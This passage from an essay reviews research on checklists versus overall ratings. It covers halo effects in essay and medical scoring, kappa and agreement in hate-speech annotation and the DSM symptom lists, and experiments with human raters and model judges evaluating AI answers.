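Sadler also reports, from conversations with university teachers, that when a total disagrees with their overall verdict, many markers adjust the item scores until the total matches the grade they think the essay deserves. Beginners sometimes decide the total first and then divide it among the items. Anyone who analyses those marks later will find that the checklist agrees closely with overall judgement, but only because the markers chose item scores to fit that judgement.

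Sadler offers an argument but no measurements. The argument also depends on trusting the overall verdict when it disagrees with the checklist, although Sadler concedes that nobody has an independent way to validate teachers' judgements of quality. A marker who prefers the overall grade may have noticed real originality, or may just have enjoyed a fluent style. Regehr and colleagues could compare their ratings with finished operations, but most essays offer no equivalent check.

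The argument also does not apply to work for which a list can state everything that matters. Sadler's example is a technical solution judged on whether it works, how efficiently it runs and how well it handles difficult cases. A list can often cover only part of what makes an AI answer good. A pharmacist can check the dose of levothyroxine against a reference work, but there are many good ways to explain it to a worried patient.

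### The halo effect and the order of scoring

The markers who adjust item scores do so deliberately, but the halo effect can also make separate scores follow a marker's general impression without the marker noticing. When this happens, a ten-item checklist gives little more information than a single overall rating.

*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* reports that, among 144 residents, ratings of nine separate competencies correlated .85 with an overall rating, while checklist scores correlated only .19 with it. Raters may have based the nine ratings on an overall impression, or the overall rating may have summarised the nine well. Either way, the nine ratings seem to have added little, since they correlated .24 with a knowledge test and the overall rating correlated .27. Checklist scores had a lower correlation with the test, .14, but with samples of this size the difference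 could be due to chance.

Halo can also make overall ratings look better than they are. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies*, a thesis from the University of Ottawa, analysed 1,587 candidates in a medical licensing examination. At each of two stations, one physician used a checklist and another used a rating scale, and both also rated how the candidate interacted with the patient. In the thesis's first study, the rating scales had internal consistencies of .87 and .79, compared with .55 and .64 for the checklists. But the scales correlated most strongly with the ratings of patient interaction. Part of the scales' consistency may therefore have come from examiners' liking for a good bedside manner, which the scales were not supposed to measure.

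Changing the order of scoring is one way to look for halo. In *The Effect of Scoring Order* (Singer and LeMahieu, 2011), trained teachers scored 257 school essays on a six-point scale. Some gave an overall score and then separate scores for six qualities, and others did the reverse. Two other groups each gave only one kind of score. The table shows the average overall score and the average scores for four of the six qualities.

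| Score | Separate scores first | Overall score first | One kind of score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Ideas | 3.22 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| Organisation | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.61 |
| Voice | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.04 |
| Grammar and spelling | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.90 |

Teachers who began with separate scores gave higher overall scores. Singer and LeMahieu conclude that whichever kind of score is given first influences the second, and they recommend giving the overall score first. They think readers find more evidence of merit when they look for it six times than when they look once. Grammar and spelling may not have shown the effect because readers score them mostly by spotting errors.

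Their table contains evidence against this explanation. Teachers who gave only separate scores also searched six times, yet they gave ideas an average of 2.88, far below the 3.22 from teachers who gave separate scores first and an overall score afterwards. No overall score had yet influenced either group. Only six teachers scored in that order, and they may just have been lenient. The statistical test could not rule this out because it treated the 257 essays as the sample.

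The teachers' comments while scoring are better evidence of halo. One teacher expected the two kinds of score to be fairly consistent and began to doubt a score when they differed. Another's comments on the separate scores filled two pages of transcript, but those on the overall score took only one sentence. Researchers recorded only eight teachers this way, but the teachers' comments fit Sadler's account.

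Under every condition, two readers' overall scores fell within a point of each other 94 to 96 per cent of the time, so the agreement figures did not reveal any problem, although the average score moved by about a fifth of a point. Singer and LeMahieu also cite a 1997 study by Wolfe, who found that the readers with the highest agreement read faster and more narrowly than others. When they thought aloud, they talked almost exclusively about features named in the rubric. They may have been good at applying a sensible rubric, but narrow reading would also lead readers to make the same errors.

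Kahneman gave army interviewers the opposite advice, to leave the overall rating until last. Singer and LeMahieu wanted an overall score as close as possible to one given alone, whereas Kahneman wanted one informed by the separate ratings, and judged it by how well recruits later performed. The essays had no such outcome to compare the scores with, so it is impossible to tell which order gave more accurate scores.

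### When overall ratings need experts

Regehr and colleagues recommend overall ratings specifically when experts give them. Their raters were qualified surgeons, and about three-quarters of the raters in the studies that Ilgen and colleagues reviewed were physicians. Sherbino describes checklists as a support for inexperienced assessors, while overall ratings let experts use the kind of reasoning they use at work. An actor playing the patient can record whether a student asked about current medicines, but it takes a doctor to judge whether the question followed sensibly from the patient's last answer.

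Checklists still depend on careful raters. In one trial, 57 observers marked an average of 86 per cent of a core set of 20 items correctly, and adding another 20 items did not significantly change their accuracy.

Who should give the rating also depends on what the rating is for. In another study, lay volunteers put themselves in the patient's place and rated the communication in each consultation. In four of five cases, their ratings did not correlate significantly with scores on a communication checklist. The volunteers needed no medical training to judge whether a candidate was listening to the patient. A patient could likewise judge whether the levothyroxine answer is easy to follow, but only someone who knows that 5 milligrams is far too much can rate its safety.

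## Written definitions that raise agreement where no outcome is known

Nobody can check most essay grades against an outside result, and the same is true of many judgements AI developers collect, such as whether a message is hateful. In these cases, researchers can measure agreement but not accuracy. One experiment on hate speech shows how much agreement a shared written definition can produce. Psychiatrists have diagnosed patients from symptom lists since 1980, and their experience shows what can happen over decades when people prioritise agreement.

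### Sixty people and 200 posts

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly assigned 60 crowdworkers in Britain to three groups of 20 and asked them all to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers chose posts on which three previous labellers had split two to one. The majority had called half of these posts hateful.

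One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, ignoring what other people might think. Another group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post was hate speech. A control group answered the same question with only a short definition, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, or its members because they belonged to it.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
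|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | .20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | .78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | .15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far a group's agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and 1 means perfect agreement. The personal-view group's agreement of 73.9 per cent was not far above chance. The figures imply that about four-fifths of that group's labels were the same, and two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 67.4 per cent of the time. Kappa is therefore (.739 − .674) / (1 − .674), or .20.

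Since people were assigned to groups at random and judged the same posts, the rise in agreement to .78 must come from the instructions. The short definition did not raise agreement. People who received it disagreed about much the same posts as people giving personal views, so they probably relied on their own opinions. The guidelines may not explain the whole rise, because that group's instructions also asked for objective judgements and told people to disregard their feelings, which the control group's did not. The posts were also chosen because they had already divided people, which left more room for improvement than a random sample would have.

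The experiment shows that guidelines can get strangers to apply the same view of hate speech, but not that the view is right. Annotators would all repeat any mistake in the guidelines, and different guidelines might have produced an equally high kappa with different labels. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, point out that Belgian law protects groups defined by their language, while Dutch law does not. Two groups of annotators, one with guidelines based on Belgian law and the other with guidelines based on Dutch law, could each agree perfectly about an insult to French speakers and reach opposite verdicts.

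In Röttger and colleagues' study, the guidelines group's kappa of .78 with 93.7 per cent agreement implies that it used one of the two labels about 83 per cent of the time. The earlier majority verdicts were split evenly between the labels, so at least a third of the group's labels must have contradicted them. The personal-view group must have contradicted the earlier verdicts nearly as often, so the guidelines need not be the cause. Kappa measures only agreement, so it can't show who was right.

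### Psychiatry's symptom lists

Early editions of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) described many disorders only vaguely. In 1974 Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss recalculated the results of six older studies, found an average kappa of .52, and concluded that the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis was "not good". Spitzer then chaired the task force that wrote DSM-III, the 1980 edition, which replaced the descriptions with lists of symptoms and rules for applying them. In the current edition, DSM-5, the entry for alcohol use disorder is a checklist of eleven equally weighted symptoms. Two symptoms are enough for a mild disorder, four for a moderate one and six for a severe one.

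| Study | Who or what it covered | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Six studies before DSM-III | 18 diagnostic categories, average | .52 |
| DSM-III trial, 1979 | Adults, joint interviews | .78 |
| DSM-III trial, 1979 | Adults, separate interviews | .66 |
| DSM-III-R study, 1992 | Psychiatric patients, average | .61 |
| DSM-III-R study, 1992 | Other people, average | .37 |
| DSM-5 trials, 2013 | Post-traumatic stress disorder | .67 |
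| DSM-5 trials, 2013 | Schizophrenia | .46 |
| DSM-5 trials, 2013 | Major depression, adults | .28 |
| DSM-5 trials, 2013 | Generalised anxiety disorder | .20 |

The DSM-III figures come from Spitzer, Forman and Nee (1979), in *DSM-III field trials*, and cover 281 adults. The researchers analysed personality and developmental disorders apart from the other disorders, and found a kappa of .61 in joint interviews and .54 in separate ones. They concluded that agreement was generally higher than under earlier editions, and gave the symptom lists as one possible reason, along with changes to the categories.

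Kirk and Kutchins (1994), in *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM*, argue that agreement hardly rose. The DSM-III trial measured agreement on broad classes of disorder, so two clinicians were scored as agreeing perfectly if one diagnosed paranoid personality disorder and the other narcissistic personality disorder. Some of the kappas of 1.00 for children came from a single patient. The clinicians had volunteered, worked with a colleague and sent in their own results, so they could have chosen easy cases. Nobody tested DSM-III directly against its predecessor. The 1992 study used a revised edition, a scripted interview and months of training, yet its average kappa for patients was only .61.

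Kirk and Kutchins also object to the words researchers use to describe kappas. In 1974 Spitzer and Fleiss called agreement on schizophrenia "no better than fair", a label they gave to kappas averaging about .5. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) rates a kappa of .46 for schizophrenia as "good".

In the DSM-5 trials, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way, then filled in a computerised checklist of symptoms. Their low agreement on depression was a surprise, since its definition had not changed from the previous edition. Earlier trials had often used carefully selected patients, or had two clinicians watch the same videotaped interview. The new trials included patients with several disorders. Two clinicians might agree on a patient's trauma diagnosis but disagree on whether to add depression and anxiety, because one of them thinks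 the trauma explains all the symptoms.

The same text also produced very different agreement in different places. For borderline personality disorder, kappa was .75 in Toronto and .34 in Houston.

Kirk and Kutchins are right that the evidence for a large rise is poor. The increase from .52 to .66 was between studies with different patients and methods, so it could have many causes, and psychiatry has no comparison of randomly assigned groups here like the one by Röttger and colleagues. But Kirk and Kutchins' comparison also can't show that the lists had no effect. Clinicians have a harder task than annotators, because a patient may tell two interviewers different things. Raters of AI answers all read the same text, so written definitions may well raise their agreement more than they did in psychiatry.

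### Agreement without validity

Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, made the best-known criticism of the DSM in *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013), a few weeks before DSM-5 appeared. He credited every edition with getting clinicians to use the same terms in the same ways, but complained that the diagnoses rested on a consensus about clusters of symptoms rather than on any laboratory measure. He compared this to classifying diseases in the rest of medicine by the type of chest pain.

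Insel also thought the manual made its own errors harder to correct. Researchers had rejected biological markers because the markers did not match DSM diagnoses. Insel compared this to abandoning the electrocardiogram because many patients with chest pain have normal traces. A faulty criterion could make the better measure look worse, as with the nurse who noticed the wrong dose. Insel announced that the institute would move its research away from DSM categories.

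Insel accepts that the manual is reliable, but Kirk and Kutchins deny it, so the two criticisms can't both be entirely right. The answer seems to depend on the disorder, since clinicians agreed fairly well about post-traumatic stress disorder and badly about depression. Both criticisms show that nobody has established the validity of the diagnoses, but not that the symptom lists made diagnoses less valid than they were under the vague descriptions the lists replaced.

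Defenders of the lists reply that researchers need shared definitions before they can test them. If two clinicians cannot agree on who is depressed, a study of depressed patients will mix different groups, making causes and treatment effects hard to detect. *DSM-5 Field Trials* makes this argument but concedes that doctors could agree perfectly about a partial sign, such as fever, and still fail to identify a disease.

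Psychiatrists have used evidence to correct some of their written definitions. Before DSM-III, the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed testing a diagnosis by its symptoms, laboratory findings, boundaries with other disorders, course over time and frequency in families. According to *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, they used these tests to show that schizophrenia with a good outlook was a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia. DSM-III then separated the two. DSM-III also had a rule that a more serious diagnosis overrode a lesser one. A large survey found that this discarded valuable information about patients with several disorders, and later editions removed part of the rule.

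The larger problem, validity, has proved harder to fix. In May 2013, Insel and the association's president-elect, Jeffrey Lieberman, said in a joint statement that the manual and its international counterpart were still the best available guide to diagnosis (Psychiatric News, 2013). In January 2026 the association published plans for the next edition. In *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM*, Oquendo and colleagues (2026) call the complaint about validity legitimate but say the field has no solution ready to adopt. Shared definitions have helped psychiatrists correct particular entries, but after more than four decades psychiatrists still lack an outside standard for most of the manual.

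### When the text is the target

Whether consistency is enough depends on what the ratings are for. If a social media company wants a model that applies its content policy, ratings are valid for that purpose when they apply the policy correctly and consistently. The policy defines what is forbidden, so a senior moderator can check labels against its text. Agreement alone still doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because two annotators might misread the same clause.

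If the company wants to know which posts frighten people or lead to violence, the same definition is only a hypothesis about harm. Twenty annotators could apply it perfectly without testing whether that hypothesis is true. Medical accuracy and the overall quality of an AI answer don't depend on what a checklist includes either, so a checklist for them is also a hypothesis.

*DSM disorders and their criteria* (2017) makes a similar distinction for psychiatry, where "criteria" means the listed symptoms. On a constitutive view, having a disorder just means meeting the criteria. On an indexical view, the criteria are fallible signs of a disorder that psychiatrists do not yet fully understand. The paper favours the indexical view, partly because on the constitutive view a diagnosis that follows the list could never be wrong. There is also evidence that symptoms left off the list for major depression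 perform about as well as those on it.

The difference matters in practice when a verdict looks wrong. If a moderator finds a post vile but the policy clearly allows it, "allowed" is still the correct label, and the moderator's objection is to the policy. But when the nurses miss a hundredfold overdose, their verdict is wrong even if they followed the checklist exactly.

Many AI checklists mix requirements with guesses about what makes an answer good. The museum curator in Lambert's example asked for exactly five artefacts, so an answer with six fails by definition, but an item on engaging language is a guess. Raters will probably agree more about the number of artefacts, so high average agreement across the list may be weak evidence about the guesses.

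### What disagreement can reveal

Röttger and colleagues argue that a company applying a policy should act on disagreement, because either an annotator has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need revising. For researchers studying what people believe, disagreement may be the finding. Röttger and colleagues cite studies which found that annotators who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and LGBTQ+ people are more likely to rate random comments as toxic. Across eight countries, people differed widely over sexually explicit language but agreed that support for mass murder was very harmful. A majority vote would hide such differences, and so would guidelines that prescribed a single view.

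Disagreement can also come from carelessness, and the labels alone don't show whether annotators were careless or had a real difference of opinion. Measuring the spread of opinion properly takes dozens or hundreds of people per post. One study that Röttger and colleagues describe had 641 annotators but covered only 15 examples. Khurana and colleagues add that researchers who want a range of views may still need to make annotators aware of racial bias, unless the bias is what they are studying.

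When a question has one correct answer, two people who disagree about it can't both be right. Helena Kraemer, a member of the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News that if two clinicians give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong, though both could be right if the patient has both disorders. If two nurses disagree about whether 5 milligrams is a safe dose, one of them is wrong, and they have a good reason to call the pharmacist. If a checklist makes both nurses mark "yes", they no longer have that reason to call, even if the dose is unsafe.

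### A standard that outsiders can read

A written standard is also useful even when it is wrong, because outsiders can inspect it and contest the verdicts it produces. A pharmacist could read the thyroid checklist before either nurse had used it and notice that no item covers whether the dose is correct. Nobody can inspect an overall rating like this unless the rater explains it. Gay activists challenged the DSM's listing of homosexuality as a mental disorder, and the association removed it in 1973. The DSM did not yet have symptom lists, but the activists had a published entry to object to. The association now runs an online system through which anyone can propose changes to the manual.

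But outsiders need access to the text. Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines that became public only after a whistleblower shared them in 2021.

Raters also have to follow the written definitions, and labels alone do not show whether they did. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) gave two pairs of annotators 200 sentences from news articles and twelve guidelines for classifying each sentence as subjective or objective. One pair chose labels in the usual way, and reported relying more on their own judgement as the study went on and consulting the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. The other pair recorded only which guidelines applied to each sentence, and the researchers converted these records into labels afterwards.

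Ruggeri and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha. In two batches of 100 sentences, agreement between the two annotators who recorded guidelines was .46 and .58 on the resulting labels, but only .29 and .39 on the guidelines themselves. They often reached the same verdict for different reasons. Some of that gap is to be expected because there were twelve guidelines and only two labels, and four annotators are too few to give precise figures. Recording the guidelines also took about 150 minutes per batch, compared with 60 for labels alone, but it lets a critic see which rule each annotator applied and dispute either the rule or its use.

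## Experiments with people rating AI answers

Röttger and colleagues could measure how much people agreed about hateful posts, but not who was right. Some experiments on AI answers measure accuracy, although often only by comparing ratings with earlier human opinions. In one experiment, splitting answers into short claims made raters slightly more accurate. In another, accuracy depended heavily on who had written the checklist.

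In 2022 DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow partly on ratings in which people judged one rule at a time, such as a rule against making threats. A year later Zeqiu Wu and others trained models on ratings in which people marked the passages of an answer that were false or irrelevant. Tom Hosking and others found that crowdworkers still tended to miss errors in assertive text when asked about one kind of error at a time.

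### Answers split into claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a screen that helps people compare two long answers. A language model splits each answer into claims, each containing one piece of information. For example, a sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films becomes one claim about writing them and another about directing them. A second model estimates how relevant each claim is to the question, and the screen shows less relevant claims in paler grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two answers, and the full text stays available.

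Raters still choose the better answer as a whole. The screen therefore changes only what they pay attention to.

The experiment had 160 participants, recruited online. Each made five comparisons with the claims and five with ordinary text, choosing the more helpful answer each time. They chose correctly 66.3 per cent of the time with the claims and 61.6 per cent with ordinary text, a gain of about one correct choice in every 21 comparisons. Comparisons with the claims took 18 seconds longer on average. If three people used ordinary text and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 67 per cent of the time, so extra raters could give a similar gain at a higher cost.

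The "correct" answer was the one that earlier crowdworkers had preferred in HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Those crowdworkers had not used the new screen, so it could not have influenced their choices. But the two groups may have shared mistaken preferences, and a tool that strengthened those preferences would also seem to improve accuracy. Shi and colleagues report that their screen made people's choices less varied and moved them towards the consensus. To reduce one likely bias, they had excluded pairs of answers that differed in length by more than 30 words.

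They also removed questions that needed specialist knowledge, including one about how a rock turns into a crystal. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about errors like a wrong dose, which a rater needs medical knowledge to spot. Only ten pairs of answers remained. The statistical test treated the participants as the sample, so it can't show whether another ten pairs would give the same result.

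The gain was 6.4 points for less certain participants, defined as everyone who rated their confidence below 5 out of 5. This group included 138 of the 160 participants, so many of them may have been fairly sure of their choices. Some participants also said that the claims made them more confident, which could have affected who counted as less certain.

Shi and colleagues had expected uncertain raters to benefit most, partly because of a simulation. A language model scored either whole answers or their separate claims, and simulated raters used these scores to choose between answers, with varying amounts of randomness. Splitting the answers into claims helped most when the choices were most random. Part of this benefit may arise because the published formula adds up the claims' scores, although the text calls the result an average. A whole answer received only one score between 0 and 1. Sums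 usually differ by more than single scores do, and in this simulation a larger difference makes a choice less random.

A smaller experiment with 36 people tested which features of the screen mattered. Accuracy was 66.7 per cent with the full version, 65.7 per cent without the lines and about 63 per cent without the grey shading. Each version received only 108 judgements, so the full version's leads amount to one and four judgements. Participants, however, rated the full version the most useful.

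Shi and colleagues recommend their method for comparing the facts in answers or how well the answers complete a task, but consider it unsuitable for judging coherence, tone or style. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims without reading the text as a whole. Others found the extra information distracting when the question was simple.

### Checklists written by people and by a model

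Unlike splitting an answer into claims, a checklist sets the criteria for a good answer, so a bad checklist can mislead even careful raters. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked two people with experience in evaluating language models to choose the better answer in 100 pairs. Their accuracy was 92.0 per cent with checklists written by people, but 61.0 per cent with checklists written by Google's Gemini model, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The 31-point gap is much too large to be due to chance.

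One request in the collection reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written checklist requires an answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written checklist has raters check the arithmetic instead. A rater who followed it would prefer an answer that assumed 3 per cent and calculated a total over one that asked for the rate, and any number of raters could agree on that choice.

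The human authors wrote their yes-or-no items from the request alone, without seeing either answer. Two people drafted each checklist separately, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping only the items that both supported. Most lists had four to six items.

In each pair, the answer that human labellers had preferred counted as correct. Zhang and colleagues took the pairs from existing collections such as HelpSteer3 and seem to have kept the original labels, though they do not say so. If so, the labels were made before the checklists and are independent of them in that sense. But the labellers and the people who wrote the checklists may still share ideas about what makes a good answer. Someone who preferred a rough figure at 3 per cent to a question about interest rates would then be wrong according to both the labels and the checklists.

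The study also had no group of people working without a checklist, so it does not compare checklists with overall ratings. Gemini's lists may have made good raters worse, or the raters may have scored about 61 per cent without a list. The second is realistic because Zhang and colleagues deliberately looked for difficult pairs, including some where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The experiment is still strong evidence that the choice of items matters.

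### Why physicians disagree

Experts often disagree even about individual checklist items. HealthBench reported that physicians agreed 55 to 75 per cent of the time on whether an AI answer met an item. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. In most cases, two physicians had judged the same answer against the same item.

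The physicians agreed in 77.5 per cent of cases. This is higher than the older figures of 55 to 75 per cent, probably because those give the rarer "not met" marks as much weight as the "met" ones. Since 77 per cent of all marks were "met", two physicians marking at random in those proportions would agree 65 per cent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about .36, well below the .78 that Röttger and colleagues obtained with detailed guidelines.

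Differences between physicians explained 2.4 per cent of the variance in the marks, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians were not the main cause of the disagreement. Differences between items explained 15.8 per cent. The remaining 81.8 per cent came from the particular case or from chance. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot separate a lasting difference of opinion from a careless mark.

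Physicians disagreed in 28.0 per cent of cases when a patient's question was ambiguous or left out important context, compared with 13.2 per cent when the question was clear. When the medical evidence itself was uncertain, the rate was 13.4 per cent, almost the same as for clear questions. For example, one physician reading a question about levothyroxine may picture a healthy young woman and another an elderly heart patient, and they may then judge the same advice differently. Adding the patient's age might help them more than rewriting the checklist item. Still, ambiguous or incomplete questions explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

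Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone will not do much to reduce disagreement, since differences between items explained only 3.6 to 6.9 per cent of it. This goes further than their data allow. The data cover only 34 items from one project, and AI models classified about 70 per cent of them as calling for a value judgement instead of a check on facts or procedure. An item that gives an exact range of safe doses might produce much less disagreement. The data also include no verified answers to check the marks against.

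In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that rating an answer sentence by sentence can raise or lower agreement between physicians, depending on what they are judging. They collected 100 real patient questions, each with one answer from physicians and two from AI models. Three of six physicians rated each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. They rated both the whole answer and up to six of its sentences, one at a time. The table shows their agreement as kappa. The sentence ratings have two figures, one for the separate ratings and one for the ratings combined into a verdict on the answer.

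| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | .74 | .90 and .88 |
| Relevance | .71 | .32 and .29 |
| Communicates risks | .24 | .43 and .27 |

A physician can check "start on 5 milligrams a day" without reading the rest of the answer, but often needs the surrounding sentences to judge whether a sentence is relevant. Risks are even harder to rate this way, because a rater marking individual sentences cannot mark a warning that is missing. This is a serious weakness if most severe errors in medical advice are omissions, as Wu and colleagues found in *First, do NOHARM*.

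The improvement in agreement on correctness may be partly due to the choice of kappa. The version Bologna and colleagues used assumes that raters would choose every category equally often by chance. If nearly all sentences are correct, physicians can mark them all as correct without much thought and still get a high kappa. The study had no verified standard, so it can't show whether physicians who judged single sentences found more of the real errors. The physicians thought sentence ratings were more accurate, but harder when context mattered.

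Rating six sentences took an average of 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the answer as a whole. Ratings based on three sentences correlated above .8 with those based on six and took about half as long. Rating three sentences makes sense for comparing the average quality of models, but it would be risky for judging safety, because a single sentence with the wrong dose might be among those the physician doesn't rate.

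### Totals that agree better than their items

Raters can disagree about most items and still give similar total scores. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) analysed ratings of 631 answers by German students to questions in economics and medicine. Two to five trained raters had scored each answer, mostly with yes-or-no items, which is the same kind of work people do when they judge AI answers with a checklist.

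One economics question asked for arguments about using personalised nudges to save energy. Agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was only .04 on whether an answer reached a clear conclusion, .17 on whether its economic argument was coherent and .31 on the number of arguments, but .65 on the total score. Across all eight questions, alpha for the total score ranged from .57 to .75. Agreement was higher on some medical items, including several about whether the student had named a particular treatment.

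Much of the difference comes from averaging, which partly cancels out errors on separate items. The six items in the energy question's total had an average alpha of .31. If all six measured the same quality and their errors were independent, the Spearman–Brown formula would predict an alpha of about .73 for the total, so its actual alpha of .65 is unsurprising.

The scoring rules probably also raised agreement. Raters first decided whether a student had made a serious attempt, and if not, every other item received the lowest mark. In about 6 per cent of these decisions, the rater found no serious attempt, and some answers were blank. Raters who agreed that a student had not tried would automatically give the same total, and a few such answers can raise alpha considerably.

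Baumartz and colleagues calculated the total score by averaging the item scores, and nobody gave an overall rating. They suggest that the raters agreed more on a holistic assessment than on the details. The higher agreement on the total supports averaging item scores as a way to reduce random error, but it does not show that the raters would have agreed if asked for one verdict. The study also could not test accuracy, because it had no agreed correct scores.

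Agreement on totals can also hide disagreement about a single vital item, such as whether a dose is safe.

### What untrained raters notice

In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people without special training became slightly better at predicting what other people had preferred. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested people without such training on a harder task and compared their marks with those of trained raters. For each of 30 Reddit posts in which people described their problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote three replies: one with no special instructions, one as a friend and one as a therapist.

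For each reply they saw, 94 American adults then answered nine questions about whether it did a particular thing and, if so, how strongly. Three questions were about soothing, such as showing that the writer's feelings were understandable. Three were about reframing, such as offering another way to see the situation. The other three were about endorsement, such as agreeing with the writer's account of who was to blame, which can sound kind while reinforcing a mistaken view of events.

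Two raters from a university counselling programme independently judged 60 of the replies. Chi and colleagues counted a behaviour as present or absent only when both raters agreed, then compared these judgements with the majority view of about three untrained raters.

| Behaviour | Present, and untrained raters saw it | Absent, and untrained raters agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
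| Endorsement | 60% | 86% |

Untrained raters missed 12 of the 30 confirmed cases of endorsement, even though they were asked about it directly. A single rater's reliability for endorsement was only .08, and averaging three raters would raise it to about .21. A checklist item can direct people's attention to a fault without giving them the knowledge to recognise it.

The standard is also limited because the two trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement (kappa = .40), and counting only the cases they agreed on probably left out the subtler ones. With 30 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 per cent.

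The same people also rated how helpful each reply was, from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.73 for the plain replies, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist, with no significant difference. In the full set of nearly 9,000 replies, model judges had found more endorsement and less reframing from the friend than from the therapist, but the helpfulness ratings did not reflect this. The ratings may still have been accurate, because a reply can be pleasant and useful to read while also endorsing a doubtful accusation. But training a model on helpfulness alone would do little to discourage endorsement.

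Everyone in the study who gave an overall rating also answered the nine questions, so the study can't show whether the questions changed how people judged helpfulness. It also can't show whether people would have noticed more or less endorsement if they had simply been asked to describe any problems.

Raters may also blend qualities they are asked to judge separately. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who scored AI answers on qualities such as usefulness and depth but relied on simpler impressions, as examiners do under the halo effect. They sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, which made factual errors easier to miss. In one case, the chatbot Le Chat wrote that no law forbids AI in public schools and mentioned an existing Portuguese measure. The evaluators gave the answer identical scores but explained them differently. These observations are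 qualitative and do not show how common the problem is.

### Very few experiments with planted errors

None of the studies described here planted errors in AI answers and had people look for them both with and without a checklist. Such experiments seem to be very rare.

*EduPanel* (2026) comes fairly close. Twelve experts in Taiwan rated 12 teaching videos, first on their own and then with an AI model's scores to consult. The researchers had replaced 26 of those scores with false ones, which the experts could detect by checking the video. They told the experts that the model could be wrong, but not that they had altered its scores. This design tests whether experts catch a model's scoring mistakes. It does not compare rating formats, because the two rounds differ in whether the experts have AI help.

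Farrow and colleagues planted errors in medical answers, but they had a model judge rather than people mark the checklists. No one has yet measured how many nurses would miss the hundredfold overdose while working through ten items, compared with how many would miss it if they just read the answer and graded it.

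## Experiments with AI models applying checklists

Researchers have tested model judges far more thoroughly than human judges, because a model can grade thousands of answers a day for very little money. In one large experiment, clearer instructions made model judges agree more with one another but not more with human experts. In another, a longer checklist made a model judge reject most of the good answers.

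### What a test with model judges can show

Researchers can compare many protocols on the same answers with a model judge because it can start fresh each time, whereas a nurse who rates an answer and then works through ten checklist items will remember the first rating. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, collected 129,770 judgements in 24 hours, and the main evaluation cost $237. That many judgements let them detect effects that an experiment with 36 or 160 people would miss.

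The results apply directly to the model judges that developers use in training, but they do not establish how people would behave, because people and models make different mistakes. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found model judges stricter than human experts about whether an answer satisfied an item, probably because the two treated partial success differently. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.7 marked an answer describing a filter for copied code as failing because it did not explicitly call the filter necessary, which the item had not required. In another case, GPT-5.4 overlooked repetitive code that the item prohibited.

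Models also don't get bored, and a model may be able to give the usual dose of levothyroxine when a crowdworker can't. A reminder that helps a person may therefore be useless to a model. These experiments are better evidence of what a protocol can do, and which part of it is responsible, than of how much it would affect people.

### Clarifying the clauses that judges dispute

Han and Kim tested whether clearer instructions reduce disagreement among judges. They used news summaries from SummEval, medical answers from HealthBench and chat replies from USR Topical-Chat, all of which came with human ratings and the instructions the raters had followed.

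An editing model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the instructions for SummEval and USR into short clauses. HealthBench already had 34 separate items. Five AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google marked a fifth of the material clause by clause. Without seeing any human ratings, the editing model rewrote the clauses the judges disagreed on most, adding examples where it could. The judges then scored the remaining material with both the original and the edited instructions.

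Almost any edit might raise agreement just by adding detail, so as a control the editing model also rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way. The table shows how much clarifying the disputed clauses changed agreement compared with the original instructions, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Data set | Agreement among judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +.069 (.046 to .092) | −.007 (−.037 to .021) |
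| HealthBench | −.012 (−.031 to .007) | −.023 (−.043 to −.003) |
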